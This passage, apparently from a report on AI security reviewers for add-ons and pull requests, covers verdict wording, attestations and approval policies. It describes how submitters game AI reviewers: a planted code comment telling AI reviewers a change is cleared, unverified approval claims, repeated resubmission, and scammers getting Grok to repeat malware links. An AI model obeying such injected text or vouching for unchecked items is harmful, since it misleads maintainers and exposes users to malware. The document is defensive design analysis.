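A verdict's confidence level is also lost when the verdict is reused. ClawScan reported high confidence in 87.1% of its verdicts, leaving about 8,700 skills with medium or low confidence. ClawHub's public summary also omits low-confidence findings, which keeps the page readable but means users cannot tell a skill with no findings from one with a doubtful finding. The confidence levels themselves need checking before anyone relies on them, and Koc and colleagues do not report how often the high-confidence verdicts were right.

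ClawHub labels unfinished audits "Pending" and failed audits "Error", but it is less careful with VirusTotal results. When it has no counts from antivirus engines to summarise, the page displays "No VirusTotal findings", which many users will take to mean that VirusTotal scanned the skill and found nothing. In the May dataset, 1,813 skills had no current VirusTotal verdict.

OpenClaw has tried to keep more of the detail with the verdict. In June it introduced Skill Cards, which list a skill's publisher, origin and abilities together with ClawScan's findings. ClawHub checks this information itself rather than relying on the publisher's description. The cards help people who open them, but some users may not, just as many buyers of SOC 2 reports never opened theirs. The guide to audits also calls them "strong safety signals" but adds that they guarantee nothing. Without a measured miss rate,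 there is no way to know how strong they are.

### When software acts on the verdict

Some verdicts are used by programs that never see the accompanying warnings. ClawHub audited a third-party skill scanner whose documentation recommends automatically approving any skill that scores between 0 and 20. The audit warns that a person or a script could install a dangerous skill because the scanner had labelled it safe. A script that reads only the score would miss limitations explained elsewhere in the documentation.

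Anthropic scans skills that members of an organisation upload to Claude. According to Anthropic, a skill that passes installs normally with no extra message, while a "warn" result shows a caution banner that the user has to acknowledge. Administrators can still look up the result. Because users see no message after a pass, the publisher has no badge to copy, but users also aren't reminded what the scan covered.

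Developers can also reuse verdicts to judge other scanners. OpenClaw's July release lets them test a scanner against the ClawHub dataset, whose reference answers are ClawScan's verdicts. A scanner scores well by matching GPT-5.5's verdicts, including the wrong ones. Koc and colleagues had asked users not to treat these verdicts as ground truth. The release also supports a separate test, SkillTrustBench, which OpenClaw's maintainers use to check proposed changes to ClawHub's settings.

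By mid-July, the release's documentation also exaggerated the study by stating that the researchers had found a combination of scanners and a judge to work better than any single scanner. The study's finding was about disagreement. The researchers recommended such a combination but did not measure whether it worked better, and their paper explicitly avoids claims about correctness.

A verdict can influence the judgement of another AI system that reads it. Shahriar and colleagues found this effect when they told models the result of an earlier check. A disclaimer may not reliably prevent it, because their warning about reassuring text helped most of the models they tested but made Claude Sonnet 4.6 perform worse. The warning concerned text from a submitter, so the results do not show how ClawScan would respond to a note about the limits of a genuine scan.

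The ClawHub dataset does not record installations, so it cannot show how people respond to these verdicts. ClawHub could test this by randomly assigning users to see either a one-word badge or a fuller result. It could then compare how often users in each group installed skills with known problems and how often they avoided harmless ones. Counting installations alone would not be enough, because a disclaimer that scared people away from every skill would look like a success.

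### Grok's replies on X

A harmful item can gain trust from an AI system even when the system gives no verdict on it. In September 2025, scammers paid X to promote video posts that carried a link in a field the platform apparently did not scan. They then asked Grok about the video's source, and Grok repeated the link in its reply.

Grok's answer was accurate in a narrow sense, because the post did give that address as its source. Nobody had asked whether the address was safe, so the case is not laundering. *Cybercriminals ‘Grok’ Their Way Past X’s Defenses to Spread Malware* (Gonzales, 2025) describes the scammers as using Grok to "vouch" for their links, which fairly describes how a reader might understand a reply from an account that X trusted.

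WeLiveSecurity, ESET's news site, classifies the case as indirect prompt injection. It doesn't meet the narrower definition used here, because the scammers made their request openly and the hidden material was a link with no instruction. Training Grok to ignore instructions in outside material would not have changed its answer. WeLiveSecurity is right, however, to warn more broadly that scammers could in theory use any assistant this way if a trusted platform lets it reply in public.

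Guardio told The Hacker News that it had found hundreds of accounts doing this within a few days. Each had published hundreds or thousands of similar posts, and typically kept posting for several days until X suspended it. The links led to fake CAPTCHA tests, data-stealing software, and other scams.

The number of victims is unknown. Gonzales writes that the method exposed millions of people to malicious websites, but the reported figures are views of posts, and most viewers may never have clicked. The reports also do not compare clicks on Grok's links with clicks on the same links from an ordinary account, so they cannot show how much Grok's standing added. Tal's statement that the replies improved the links' reputation with search engines is plausible, but Tal gives no measurements.

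*Criminals are Grokking their way into your devices* (Çıtak, 2025) reports that X had made no official statement by 8 September, although its engineers had acknowledged the problem to researchers. The news reports mention account suspensions but no change to Grok or to the checks on promoted posts. Suspending an account stops it from posting, but other accounts can still use the same method.

A warning about the limits of AI safety checks would have helped little here, because Grok had not presented its reply as a safety check. If X had extended its ban on links in promoted posts to Grok's replies beneath them, it could have blocked the links without relying on Grok to judge whether they were safe.

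## How to word an assessment that may be gamed

An operator can't stop a publisher from copying only the word "benign" out of a longer record, but it can put the most important limits in the verdict itself. Anyone who removes them then has to alter the verdict, not just quote it.

### What a scoped assessment states

A scoped assessment reports what the reviewer did as well as what it concluded. The examples in this table are for an invented add-on that copies calendar entries into a spreadsheet.

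| Element | Example | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| What the reviewer examined | Version 1.4, with its hash, on 2 December | The publisher applying the result to a later version |
| The question | Do the files send data anywhere other than the spreadsheet? | Readers taking the result as an answer to a different question |
| What the reviewer checked directly | It traced every line that uses the network | A guess passing for an observation |
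| What rests on the submitter's word | The description says that the spreadsheet is private | The submitter's claim reappearing as the reviewer's finding |
| What the reviewer did not see | A web page that the instructions link to | An unread part counting as a clean one |
| What it found | One connection, to the spreadsheet service | A bare "approved" that nobody can check |
| What the result does not establish | That the linked page is harmless | An advertisement claiming more than the review did |

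Separating what the reviewer checked from what the submitter claimed matters most against manipulation. In many of the SEVRA-BENCH failures, agents repeated the submitter's explanation as though they had confirmed it. A reviewer that has to list that explanation under "the submitter's word" can still get the verdict wrong, but a reader can see which part nobody checked.

The software around the model should fill in some of these elements, because a model may not know that it received only part of a file. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published description of how its models should behave, notes a similar problem in ChatGPT, which drops parts of very long conversations without the user necessarily knowing what the model can still see. The program that shortens a file can record exactly what it removed, along with the hash and the date. Using other software also protects these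 fields from a submitter who manages to steer the model, since that submitter can influence anything the model writes.

These elements are advice inferred from documented failures, such as the "clean" add-ons whose links led to malware, rather than from an experiment comparing formats.

### "Safe", "no problems found" and narrower claims

A reviewer that has read some files cannot support calling an item "safe", because that is a claim about everything the item might do, including in situations nobody examined.

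"No problems found" is better because it describes a search, but it leaves out what the reviewer searched for and where. It would be literally true even if a scanner timed out before opening the file. ClawHub's "No VirusTotal findings" has the same defect, because it can appear when there are no results to summarise.

"No code that steals passwords found in version 1.4" names the type of problem and the version. Someone about to install version 1.5 can see that the statement doesn't cover it. Naming the type matters just as much. Suppose 100 of 10,000 items are harmful, of which 40 steal passwords and 60 do something else. A reviewer that looks only for password theft catches 36 of the 40, misses all 60, and passes 95% of the harmless items.

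| Chance that an item | Before review | After a pass |
|---|---|---|
| steals passwords | 0.40% | 0.04% |
| is harmful in any way | 1.00% | 0.68% |

The review cuts the risk it was designed for by nine-tenths and the overall risk by only a third. A reader who sees "no problems found" will probably assume the larger reduction applies to the overall risk.

A submitter can exploit narrow wording too. Someone with an abusive proxy could request a phishing check, pass it honestly, and display the result. So the operator or the relying party should choose what the assessment checks for, and the reader still has to decide whether that covers the danger that worries them.

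### Reasonable and limited assurance

Accountants have long had to word conclusions for readers who will not see the evidence. The IAASB, the board that sets international auditing standards, publishes the main international rules for subjects other than past financial accounts in *International Standard on Assurance Engagements (ISAE) 3000 (Revised)* (2022). These rules distinguish two levels of assurance.

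For *reasonable assurance*, the accountant gathers enough evidence to state a positive conclusion, such as that a report follows the stated criteria in all important respects. This level of assurance is high but not a guarantee. For *limited assurance*, the accountant does less work and accepts a greater risk of being wrong. According to Ciferi, an online guide to the standard, the work is mainly asking questions and checking whether the information is plausible, though it has to be more than nominal. The accountant then words the conclusion negatively, writing that "nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe" that the information departs from the criteria.

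Most AI verdicts are closer to limited assurance. The reviewer read what the submitter provided, perhaps ran a few searches, and noticed nothing wrong. "Approved" makes this sound like a positive conclusion. The reviewer would have a stronger case for positive wording if it had run the code, followed every route to the changed part, and confirmed the submitter's claims from independent records, but only for the question it had investigated.

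A single report can combine reasonable and limited assurance, and one of the model reports that IAASB (2025) published for its new sustainability standard, ISSA 5000, does so. An AI reviewer could similarly state outright that a file matches no entry in a named malware database, but say only that it noticed nothing harmful when it read the file's instructions.

ISSA 5000 replaces ISAE 3000 for sustainability information covering periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026 (IAASB, 2025). ISAE 3000 still covers other subjects, with narrow amendments to its rules on using outside experts that take effect for engagements beginning on or after the same date (IAASB, 2026).

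Accountants can also restrict who may rely on a report. SOC 2 reports are normally meant for customers and others who know enough about the service to understand them, and companies often share them only under a confidentiality agreement. An AI verdict could similarly state its purpose, for example "for maintainers deciding whether to merge this change". A publisher could still quote the verdict in an advertisement, but the statement would make the misuse obvious and give the operator grounds to object.

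The comparison with accountants fails in important ways. An accountant who signs a careless report can be sued or lose their licence, whereas a model faces neither penalty and its operator's terms often disclaim responsibility. Professional rules require accountants to be independent of the company they examine, but a marketplace that reviews add-ons may want a large catalogue, and a developer testing its own product may choose the judge. Accountants also know who their client is, but a pull request can come from an account created that morning, and its owner can return under another name after a rejection.

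The negative form, "nothing has come to our attention," is weaker when the submitter is hostile, because a hostile submitter is trying to keep things from the reviewer's attention. The phrase is reassuring when the reviewer has a duty to look and something to lose by not looking. An AI reviewer that uses it should also list its procedures, so that readers can judge how hard it looked. Its operator can also report a miss rate, measured by running the same reviewer over thousands of items whose true status is known, which an accounting firm would find difficult to produce.

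### One pull request, two verdicts

In this invented case, a web service lets users import pictures from any address they type in. A pull request removes the check that stops the service from fetching pages inside the company's network. According to its description, a network gateway already blocks internal addresses and the security team has approved the change. The pull request also adds a code comment telling AI reviewers that the change has been cleared.

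| Element | Poor verdict | Better verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Approved. | Not approved. A maintainer needs to confirm the gateway rule. |
| Found | No issues found. | 1. Unless the gateway blocks internal addresses, users could read internal pages. 2. A comment added on line 12 tells AI reviewers that the change has been cleared. |
| Examined | (nothing) | The latest commit on 4 December: 9 changed lines in 2 files, and the 3 places that call the changed function. |
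| Question | (nothing) | Can a user make the service fetch a page it should not? |
| Checked directly | All tests pass. | The project's tests pass, but none of them tries an internal address. No other code in this project blocks one. |
| Submitter's word | The removed check was redundant, and the security team has signed off. | The description says that a gateway blocks internal addresses and that the security team approved the change. Neither claim has independent support. |
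| Not seen | (nothing) | The gateway's settings and the security team's records. |
| Not established | (nothing) | Whether the rest of the service is secure, or why someone added the comment. |

The reviewer who wrote the poor verdict checked only the test result, which has no bearing on the danger, and took the rest from the submitter. But the verdict reads like the work of a competent reviewer, so a maintainer reading it will reasonably think the reviewer confirmed the security team's approval.

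The better verdict leaves open whether the change is malicious and identifies the fact that would settle the question. The gateway may well exist, in which case the change could be harmless. The comment is a separate finding because it would be worth knowing about even if the gateway claim is true. A reviewer that silently ignored the comment would have avoided the trap but kept useful evidence from the maintainer.

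The better verdict also leaves out any claim that the comment had no influence, because a model is in a poor position to know that about itself. The operator can learn more by rerunning the review without the comment and comparing the results, preferably several times, since verdicts can vary by chance.

The outcome and the findings come first because a maintainer with dozens of pull requests to get through won't read eight rows for each one. The assessment of a corrected spelling mistake could be just two lines. The example only illustrates the format, and only a trial with real maintainers could measure whether it improves their decisions.

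### What developers tell their models

OpenAI's 2025 *Model Spec* supports several parts of this format. It ranks instructions by authority, with its own rules first, followed by instructions from OpenAI, the application's developer and the user. Quoted text, untrusted text and tool output have no authority unless someone with authority explicitly gives them some. A comment inside a submitted file should therefore not be able to change a reviewer's task.

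Under the same Spec rules, unquoted plain text in a user's message counts as a possible instruction, so an operator's software that pastes a pull request's description into that message unquoted gives the submitter the user's authority. Keuper's injected text was in the same position. Operators should mark submissions as quoted or untrusted, but they should not expect much protection from that alone, since marking made no measurable difference to attacks in tests by Li and colleagues.

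A model could give the comment on line 12 no authority, never mention it, and still follow the Spec perfectly. An operator who wants such text included in the findings has to ask for it.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds the ranking of authority fundamentally unchanged and notes that manipulation by third parties is now one of the Spec's main categories of risk. The revision makes honesty and transparency one of five core values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this means being truthful about what a model knows, does and is uncertain about. A reviewer that read a tenth of a file and reported "no issues found" would fall short of that standard, as would one that presented a submitter's claim as its own finding.

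According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an earlier revision in August added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. A pull request that cites an approval nobody can find relies on such a premise.

This guidance describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, which may differ from how they actually behave. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German report on the October revision, quotes the company's statement that its models in production "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". The 2025 version contained nearly the same sentence. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. A plausible but unverified claim from a stranger is one such case.

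Mowshowitz contrasts the Spec's rules of action with Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which emphasizes character and virtue. An operator can't learn from either approach how a particular model will word a particular verdict, and has to test it, for instance by giving the model submissions with a missing file or an unsupported claim and counting how often the verdict mentions the problem.

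### Requiring evidence for each statement

Torres, Cheng and Hu (2026), in *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, tested a format that resembles a scoped assessment for triaging anti-money-laundering (AML) alerts. Most of these alerts are false alarms, and someone has to decide whether to dismiss each one, keep watching the customer or escalate the case to an investigator.

In their system, software first collects a small set of evidence for each alert, such as transactions, customer details, the bank's policies and similar past cases. Every item has an identifier. The model then recommends a decision and explains it, citing at least one item in every paragraph and keeping supporting evidence apart from contradicting or missing evidence. Another program checks that each cited item exists and that amounts and dates match. If a check fails, the model gets an error message and has to try again.

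The researchers added *counterfactual checks* because a model can cite a document that played no part in its decision. The system changes or removes a fact described as important in the explanation, then runs the model again. If a large cash deposit was supposedly the main reason for escalating a case, deleting the deposit should change the recommendation or at least the explanation.

Torres and colleagues tested the system mainly on SynthAML10, a public dataset of 20,000 artificial alerts modelled on confidential data from a Danish bank, but also used a simulator. They compared a model that saw only the alert and some transactions, a model that had to cite the collected evidence, and the full system.

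| Measure | Model alone | With evidence to cite | With counterfactual checks as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious alerts that it escalated | 60% | 73% | 75% |
| Escalated alerts that were suspicious | 31% | 49% | 53% |
| Citations that pointed to an existing item | 62% | 96% | 98% |
| Sentences whose cited evidence contained the details they mentioned | 54% | 83% | 88% |
| Appropriate change after losing a key item | 39% | 57% | 76% |
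| Inconsistent numbers or dates | 11% | 6% | 3% |
| Invented or unsupported policy claims | 14% | 5% | 2% |

The full system did best on every measure in the table, but the first comparison is hard to interpret. The model alone lacked the policies and past cases, so it had much less to cite, and its lower accuracy may reflect missing information rather than the freedom to write without citations. The comparison between the last two columns is fairer because both systems had the same kinds of evidence. It suggests counterfactual checks made the explanations considerably more faithful to the decisions and the decisions slightly more accurate. The study gives no margins of error, so the two-point gain in escalated alerts may be due to chance.

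The full system still failed to escalate a quarter of the suspicious alerts. A simple rule-based system in the same study escalated slightly more of them (78%), but only 18% of its escalations were correct. The model's main benefit was fewer false alarms. That would save investigators a great deal of time, but it would not make a dismissed alert stronger evidence of innocence.

The citation scores also measure less than they seem to. A sentence counted as supported if its names or figures appeared in the cited item, even if the item didn't justify the conclusion. An explanation based on a forged invoice could therefore get a perfect citation score. Nobody in the study tried to deceive the model. The researchers describe a test with conflicting or incomplete evidence but report no results from it, and they don't name the models they used.

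There is some experimental support for requiring citations, but it comes from artificial data and honest evidence. When a review may be gamed, each cited item also needs a label showing whether the submitter supplied it. Otherwise, a citation to the bank's own transaction record looks the same as a citation to a letter from the customer.

### How much to tell the submitter

For 58% of alerts, the full system could identify a small change that would reverse the decision. This helps an investigator decide what to look into next, but a money launderer could use it to see what to change. Torres and colleagues recommend showing this information only to authorised analysts and logging who has seen it.

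Whenever a reviewer explains why it rejected a change, it gives an honest programmer the information needed to fix it, but an attacker can use the same explanation to prepare the next attempt. In the invented example of five tries, learning from each rejection raised the share of harmful items that got through from 41% to 85%.

A sensible rule is to ask what a submitter would have to do to address the stated reason. "This code sends saved passwords to an outside server" is fairly safe to disclose, because an honest author will remove the code and an attacker must either remove it or hide it better. "The file scored 0.52 and the limit is 0.50" barely helps an honest author, but it lets an attacker make small changes and watch the score fall. Alibaba's commercial judge gave submitters this kind of feedback.

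The operator can also give different people different amounts of detail. The submitter would learn about the defect, while the maintainer or investigator would see the full reasoning, including any signs of manipulation and what would have changed the result. This works for a bank or an app store but is harder on a public code project, where everybody reads the same comments. Banks sometimes have to withhold detail, because many countries forbid a bank to tell customers that it has reported them to the authorities.

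If an operator keeps a reviewer's reasons secret, honest submitters can't correct a false alarm, and outsiders can't discover that the reviewer is unfair or broken. Secrecy also achieves little when attackers can run the reviewer themselves. With the open-source release of ClawScan, for example, anyone can test an add-on on something close to ClawHub's system as often as they like before submitting it. The operator then gains more from limiting and recording the attempts it can see than from giving vague answers.

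These rules are also reasoned advice. One way to test them would be to give different groups of attackers full, brief or no reasons, and count how many tries each group needs. The test would also have to measure how long honest authors take to fix their work, since a policy that stops attackers by exhausting everyone would look good if only the attackers' tries were counted.

### Caveats that carry information

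A line such as "this review may contain errors" is true of every review, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and readers learn nothing about the item from it. A more specific warning can be informative, though readers may not heed it.

"The reviewer read 376 KB of a 4 MB file" is informative because most reviews would not include it. Operators could put permanent limits in a fixed description of the service and mention in the verdict only the limits that apply to the item being reviewed. The IAASB's model reports for accountants similarly include a separate form for a *qualified* conclusion, in which the accountant accepts the information except for a stated problem. Readers can therefore distinguish an unusual reservation from the standard text in every report.

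A cautious model can easily attach caveats meant for specific cases to nearly every verdict, since almost every submission contains something unverified. An operator can check for this by counting how often each caveat appears. If "could not confirm the author's explanation" appears on 95% of verdicts, it belongs in the general description, or the reviewer needs better access to the project's records.

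A submitter might also try to hide the important caveat by making 20 claims that nobody can verify, which could produce 20 lines of caveats. The verdict should therefore list only the claims its conclusion depends on. In the invented pull request, that means the gateway claim. The verdict also mentions the security team's approval because a maintainer might otherwise accept it instead of checking the gateway.

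### Probabilities under attack

A probability can become miscalibrated when attackers adapt, even though "2% likely to be harmful" is more precise than "low risk" and shorter than a list of limits.

Suppose a reviewer is well calibrated on ordinary submissions, so that of 1,000 items it rates as 2% likely to be harmful, 20 are. Attackers then disguise 80 more harmful items well enough to get the same rating. Now 100 of 1,080 are harmful, or about 9%, but the reviewer still reports 2% for each item, so the change can't be detected from any individual verdict.

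An operator has to test calibration on items that people have tried to disguise, and keep testing as their methods change. Calibration also depends on how common attacks are. A score calibrated on a test set in which half the items are harmful will be far too high for a marketplace where 1% are. Many models also produce numbers that look like probabilities but have never been compared with outcomes. Torres and colleagues describe the confidence level their system gives with each decision as calibrated, but their results include no measure of calibration.

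Without such tests, an operator would do better to report a result from the reviewer's record, such as "in a November test, it missed 30 of 200 disguised attempts to steal passwords". This describes the reviewer, not the particular item, and new attacks may succeed more often than the old ones. But readers can see what evidence the statement is based on and how old it is.

### Voicing suspicion

Every submission in SEVRA-BENCH was deceptive, so the agents that described submissions as deceptive were right. Outside that test, most submitters are honest. Suppose half of harmful submissions contain text addressed to AI systems, but so do 2% of harmless ones, perhaps because the project includes instructions for coding assistants. If 100 of 10,000 submissions are harmful, a reviewer that treats such text as proof of an attack will accuse 50 attackers and 198 honest people, so about four in five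 of its accusations will be false.

The text is still a useful warning sign, since a submission that contains it is about 20 times as likely to be harmful as one picked at random. The reviewer can report it without guessing at a motive by writing, for example, "A comment added on line 12 tells AI reviewers that the change has been cleared," which anyone can confirm by opening the file. "The author tried to manipulate this review" is an inference, because the author may have copied the comment from a template or worked on a file that somebody else had altered.

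Vague language isn't kinder to the author, because if the reviewer mentions only "some concerns", the maintainer can't assess them and the author can't answer them. If the reviewer gives an exact quotation or line number, the maintainer can ask the author about the comment before deciding anything, in private if the project is public. An author with an innocent explanation can usually give it in a sentence, and the maintainer can check it against the file's history.

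## Limiting what a verdict can authorise

Even a carefully worded verdict can be wrong, and people or programs may act on it before anyone finds out. An operator can limit the damage by restricting which files a verdict covers, how long it lasts and what it permits. Software engineers already have tools for much of this. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a set of rules for showing where software came from and who approved it. in-toto provides a common format for *attestations*, signed statements about particular files.

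### Tying a verdict to the exact files

An attestation identifies its subject by hash, as ClawHub's scan records do. SLSA (2023) gives an example attestation for a human code review, which lists the hash of one commit, the result "PASSED", a link to the review and the time. An AI review could use the same format with the model's name added. Software that checks the hash will reject the verdict if the file has changed, so a submitter can't get a harmless version approved and then swap in a harmful one.

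The hash function has to be strong. An older edition of SLSA's *Threats & mitigations* warns that an attacker could prepare a harmless and a harmful file with the same hash under the outdated SHA-1 function, so it calls for stronger functions such as SHA-256.

A hash doesn't record where the code will run. Code that deletes files may be fine in a clean-up tool but alarming in a calendar add-on. SLSA's *Source*, the part of the rules that covers approving changes, therefore limits an approval to one context, such as one branch of one project.

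Storing verdicts by hash also preserves mistakes. Datadog, which sells tools for monitoring software, uses language models to check the packages it depends on. Doutre, Peronnet and colleagues explain in *From single pull requests to full software packages* that the company stores each verdict under the package's hash to avoid paying for the same review twice. If a verdict is wrong, every later lookup returns the same wrong answer. When a package is upgraded, the system can examine only the newly added code, so malware it missed in one version may go unexamined in the next.

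### What a signature proves

A signature stops a publisher from inventing a verdict or changing "suspicious" to "benign", if someone checks it. The relying party also has to know whose signature to expect, because an attacker can sign a favourable verdict with their own valid key. SLSA requires software to accept only specific pairings of signer and reviewer.

A package can carry a valid signature and still be malicious. On 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious package files under the name of TanStack, a project that makes JavaScript libraries. According to SLSA (2026), the packages carried valid attestations because the attackers ran their code inside the project's own build system and stole the credential it used to identify itself. The attestations correctly named the project, the build system and the procedure, so a check that the packages came from the expected builder would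 have passed.

SLSA says that a build system meeting its level 3 would have prevented this attack, because at that level one build can't interfere with another or reach the signing key. npm's built-in attestations meet only level 2. AI reviewers need the same separation, especially if they run submitted code, which must not be able to reach the key that signs the verdict.

Isolation doesn't help when the reviewer is wrong, because a well-protected signing system will sign a mistaken approval like any other. In the TanStack case, the useful warning came from a different record, which showed that both runs that published the malicious packages had failed. SLSA's standard checking tools do not check whether a run failed. In SLSA's view, an alert for packages published by failed runs would have caught the attack within minutes.

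Signing adds a fairly short delay. Slides from OWASP's *From 0 to SLSA Level 3* put it at 30 to 90 seconds per run of the build system, or about 15 seconds after tuning. They also warn developers to expect new errors, such as missing attestations.

### Expiry, rescans and revocation

SLSA's verification summary format records when a verification took place but has no field for an expiry date, so the relying party has to decide when a summary is too old to accept. An expiry date stops a publisher from relying indefinitely on a review that predates newer detection methods. It does little against an attacker who needs the false verdict for only a few hours.

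A submitter could also hold two unexpired verdicts and show only the better one. Similarly, in-toto acknowledges that it doesn't by itself stop an attacker from presenting an older, unexpired layout, the file that specifies which steps a piece of software must go through. A relying party can avoid the problem by asking the reviewer for its latest verdict instead of accepting a copy from the submitter.

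Shorter verdict lifetimes mean more reviews. Doutre and colleagues estimate that checking a package of median size costs $0.025, so rechecking 10,000 such packages would cost $250 a month if done monthly and about $7,500 a month if done daily. If the scanner becomes able to recognise a piece of malware at a random point in the month, the wrong verdict would stay in force for about 15 days on average with monthly checks and half a day with daily checks. Rescanning is worth the money only if something has changed, such as the model, the list of known malware or a page that the item links to.

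When a rescan finds a problem, the operator has to withdraw the earlier verdict, which can be harder than issuing a new one. According to GitHub's *Recent improvements to Artifact Attestations* (2025), once a file has passed verification, adding another attestation cannot change that result. A new attestation that the file is malicious would therefore not make it fail. Somebody has to delete the old one, and in July 2025 GitHub added tools for deleting attestations, including those linked to malicious files (GitHub, 2025).

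Deleting a verdict doesn't erase the copies people have already saved or remove the software from their computers. A malicious publisher has no reason to delete a favourable verdict, so the reviewer should be able to revoke it. If verdicts have short expiry dates, the reviewer can decline to renew one instead of revoking it.

### Treating "not assessed" as a stop

GitHub's rule makes it harder to withdraw a verdict, but there is a good reason to design checks this way. The in-toto framework recommends rules under which ignoring an attestation can never turn a refusal into permission. Its example contrasts "deny if a 'has vulnerabilities' attestation exists" with "deny unless a 'no vulnerabilities' attestation exists". If a scan crashes or an attacker suppresses the report, the first rule lets the file through, while the second keeps it blocked.

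The second rule deals with malware that provokes a refusal and with files too large to read. Gradle, which makes software build tools, gives an example of a rule that lets a package into production only if it has a verification summary. But a summary can record "FAILED" as well as "PASSED", so the operator needs another rule about the result. Neither rule helps if the reviewer read the whole file and wrongly passed it.

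An AI reviewer can also approve a change without showing that some files went unread. Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes the company's internal reviewer, which uses up to seven specialised agents to examine a change and a coordinating agent to give the verdict. Before the agents start, ordinary software removes some files, including compressed code and the lists that fix the versions of outside packages. This saves money and cuts noise, but the approval doesn't cover those files. The verdict should list them as not assessed, and another tool, such as a package scanner, should check them.

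Stopping whenever a verdict is missing has a drawback too, because a fault at the model's supplier can delay an urgent repair. At Cloudflare, a human reviewer can comment "break glass" to force an approval whatever the AI found. Engineers did this 288 times in the first month, on 0.6% of merge requests (GitLab's term for pull requests). Cloudflare is proud of the low figure, which suggests the system rarely obstructs engineers. The figure doesn't measure how often the AI misses a problem, since nobody needs to override a mistaken approval.

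### Keeping a record of earlier attempts

An approval on the third try can be much weaker evidence than one on the first, so the operator needs to know about earlier attempts. The hash can't link them, because every edit produces a new hash. A log has to connect them in some other way, such as by pull request, account or code similarity.

When a developer changes a merge request, Cloudflare's coordinator receives its own previous review and has to repeat any finding the developer hasn't fixed, so a submitter can't get rid of an objection just by asking again until the model misses it. Repeat reviews are normal. The system carried out 131,246 reviews of 48,095 merge requests, an average of 2.7 each, so the number of attempts alone is a poor sign of dishonesty. Rewriting the explanation without changing the code is a stronger sign.

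Cloudflare's rules also treat a finding as resolved if a developer replies "won't fix". That may be reasonable among colleagues who can be asked about it later. A project that accepts changes from strangers should let only a maintainer close a finding. Even then, someone who opens a new account and rearranges the code may not be matched to their earlier entries in the log.

### Whether an AI approval counts towards a merge

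Many projects on GitHub require a certain number of approvals before anyone can merge a change. In 2025, GitHub's documentation stated that its AI reviewer, Copilot, always left a comment, which did not count towards that number. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced on 1 September that Copilot's reviews now all include an assessment of whether the change is ready, and that administrators can let Copilot give approvals that do count. The feature is in public preview and off by default.

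Datadog instead uses its AI reviewer to look for malicious changes and alert the company's security engineers, as Lamb, Hamsen and colleagues describe in *Detecting malicious pull requests at scale with LLMs*.

| System | Effect of a favourable verdict | Effect of an unfavourable verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot, default setting | A comment | A comment |
| Copilot, approvals enabled | One of the required approvals | No approval, so somebody else has to give it |
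| Cloudflare | An approval | Withdrawal of the AI's earlier approval, or a block |
| Datadog | No alert | An alert to a security engineer |

Someone who fools Datadog's system avoids an alert, but the change still needs the same approvals as before. If Copilot's approvals are enabled, fooling it gains an attacker one of the approvals the change needs to reach the product. Cloudflare's system is explicitly biased towards approval, and a single warning in an otherwise clean change does not prevent it from approving. Yet Cloudflare calls the AI review an initial pass and writes that it "isn't a replacement for human code review, at least not yet".

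GitHub cancels Copilot's approval when someone adds new commits, as it does a person's, and lets administrators choose which parts of a project Copilot may approve. Administrators need to choose carefully, because a file's location doesn't show what the file does. SLSA's *Threats & mitigations* gives the example of a project that exempts documentation from review, which lets an attacker submit a harmful program disguised as a help file.

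Copilot's instructions are another weak point. A project can put guidance for the reviewer in special files. According to GitHub's documentation, Copilot reads these files from the branch under review so that developers can test changes to the guidance before merging them. The submitter can therefore change the reviewer's instructions, which matters much more when the resulting approval counts. A project that enables approvals should keep those files out of the areas Copilot may approve, so that a person has to look at any change to them.

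SLSA is stricter than GitHub. Its highest level for source code requires two "trusted persons", defined as humans, to agree to every change. A change written by one person and approved only by Copilot could meet a GitHub project's requirement for one approval, but it would not meet SLSA's standard. An organisation can exempt a "trusted robot", but only if no single person can influence the robot's code, and a reviewer that takes guidance from the submitter's branch probably does not meet that condition.

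GitHub applies the two-person idea to code that Copilot writes. According to GitHub, an approval from the person who asked for the code doesn't count, and someone else has to approve it.

### A second kind of evidence

Datadog's package scanner has two stages. A cheap model screens everything, and a stronger one, which can search the code and look up the author's history, investigates whatever the first model flags. On 690 test changes, the second stage raised accuracy from 97.4% to 99.86% and cut false alarms from 17 to 0.

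Those figures imply about 18 errors before the second stage and one after. With no false alarms left, the remaining error must be a miss, and there was about one miss to begin with, so the second stage seems to have removed every false alarm and no misses. It could not have caught a miss, because changes that the first model passes never reach it. This is a sensible way to save engineers' time, but protection against a false benign verdict requires a second check on the items that passed.

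That check should also rely on different evidence, because a second language model may miss the same things as the first. SLSA describes independent *rebuilders*, who compile a package from its source code on their own machines. If their result differs from the published package, somebody may have tampered with the original build. But this comparison can't detect harmful code that is already in the source, because both versions will contain it.

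No operator can run every check on every item, so the strictest ones belong just before steps that are hard to undo. A project can reverse a merge fairly easily before release, but it can't undo the theft of a password or recall a program that thousands of people have already run. An AI's approval could be enough to merge a change into a test version, while the release would require a person's approval.

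Waiting can also serve as a check. Datadog detected a malicious version of the package node-ipc within five minutes and told its customers less than 50 minutes later. A customer who waited an hour before installing any new release would have had the warning in time. But waiting also delays urgent repairs, and it works only if someone else examines the release in the meantime.

### Human reviewers as the backstop

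The case for letting AI reviewers approve changes is that people can't review code as fast as AI now writes it. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had committed to doubling merged pull requests per engineer. By April 2026, that rate was 2.09 times its earlier level. According to a summary by Daniel Vaughan (2026), the load on each reviewer roughly doubled and automated review overtook human review, while the share of changes later reversed held steady.

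The steady reversal rate is encouraging evidence about ordinary bugs but weaker evidence about deliberate attacks, because people can reverse a hidden flaw only after they notice it.

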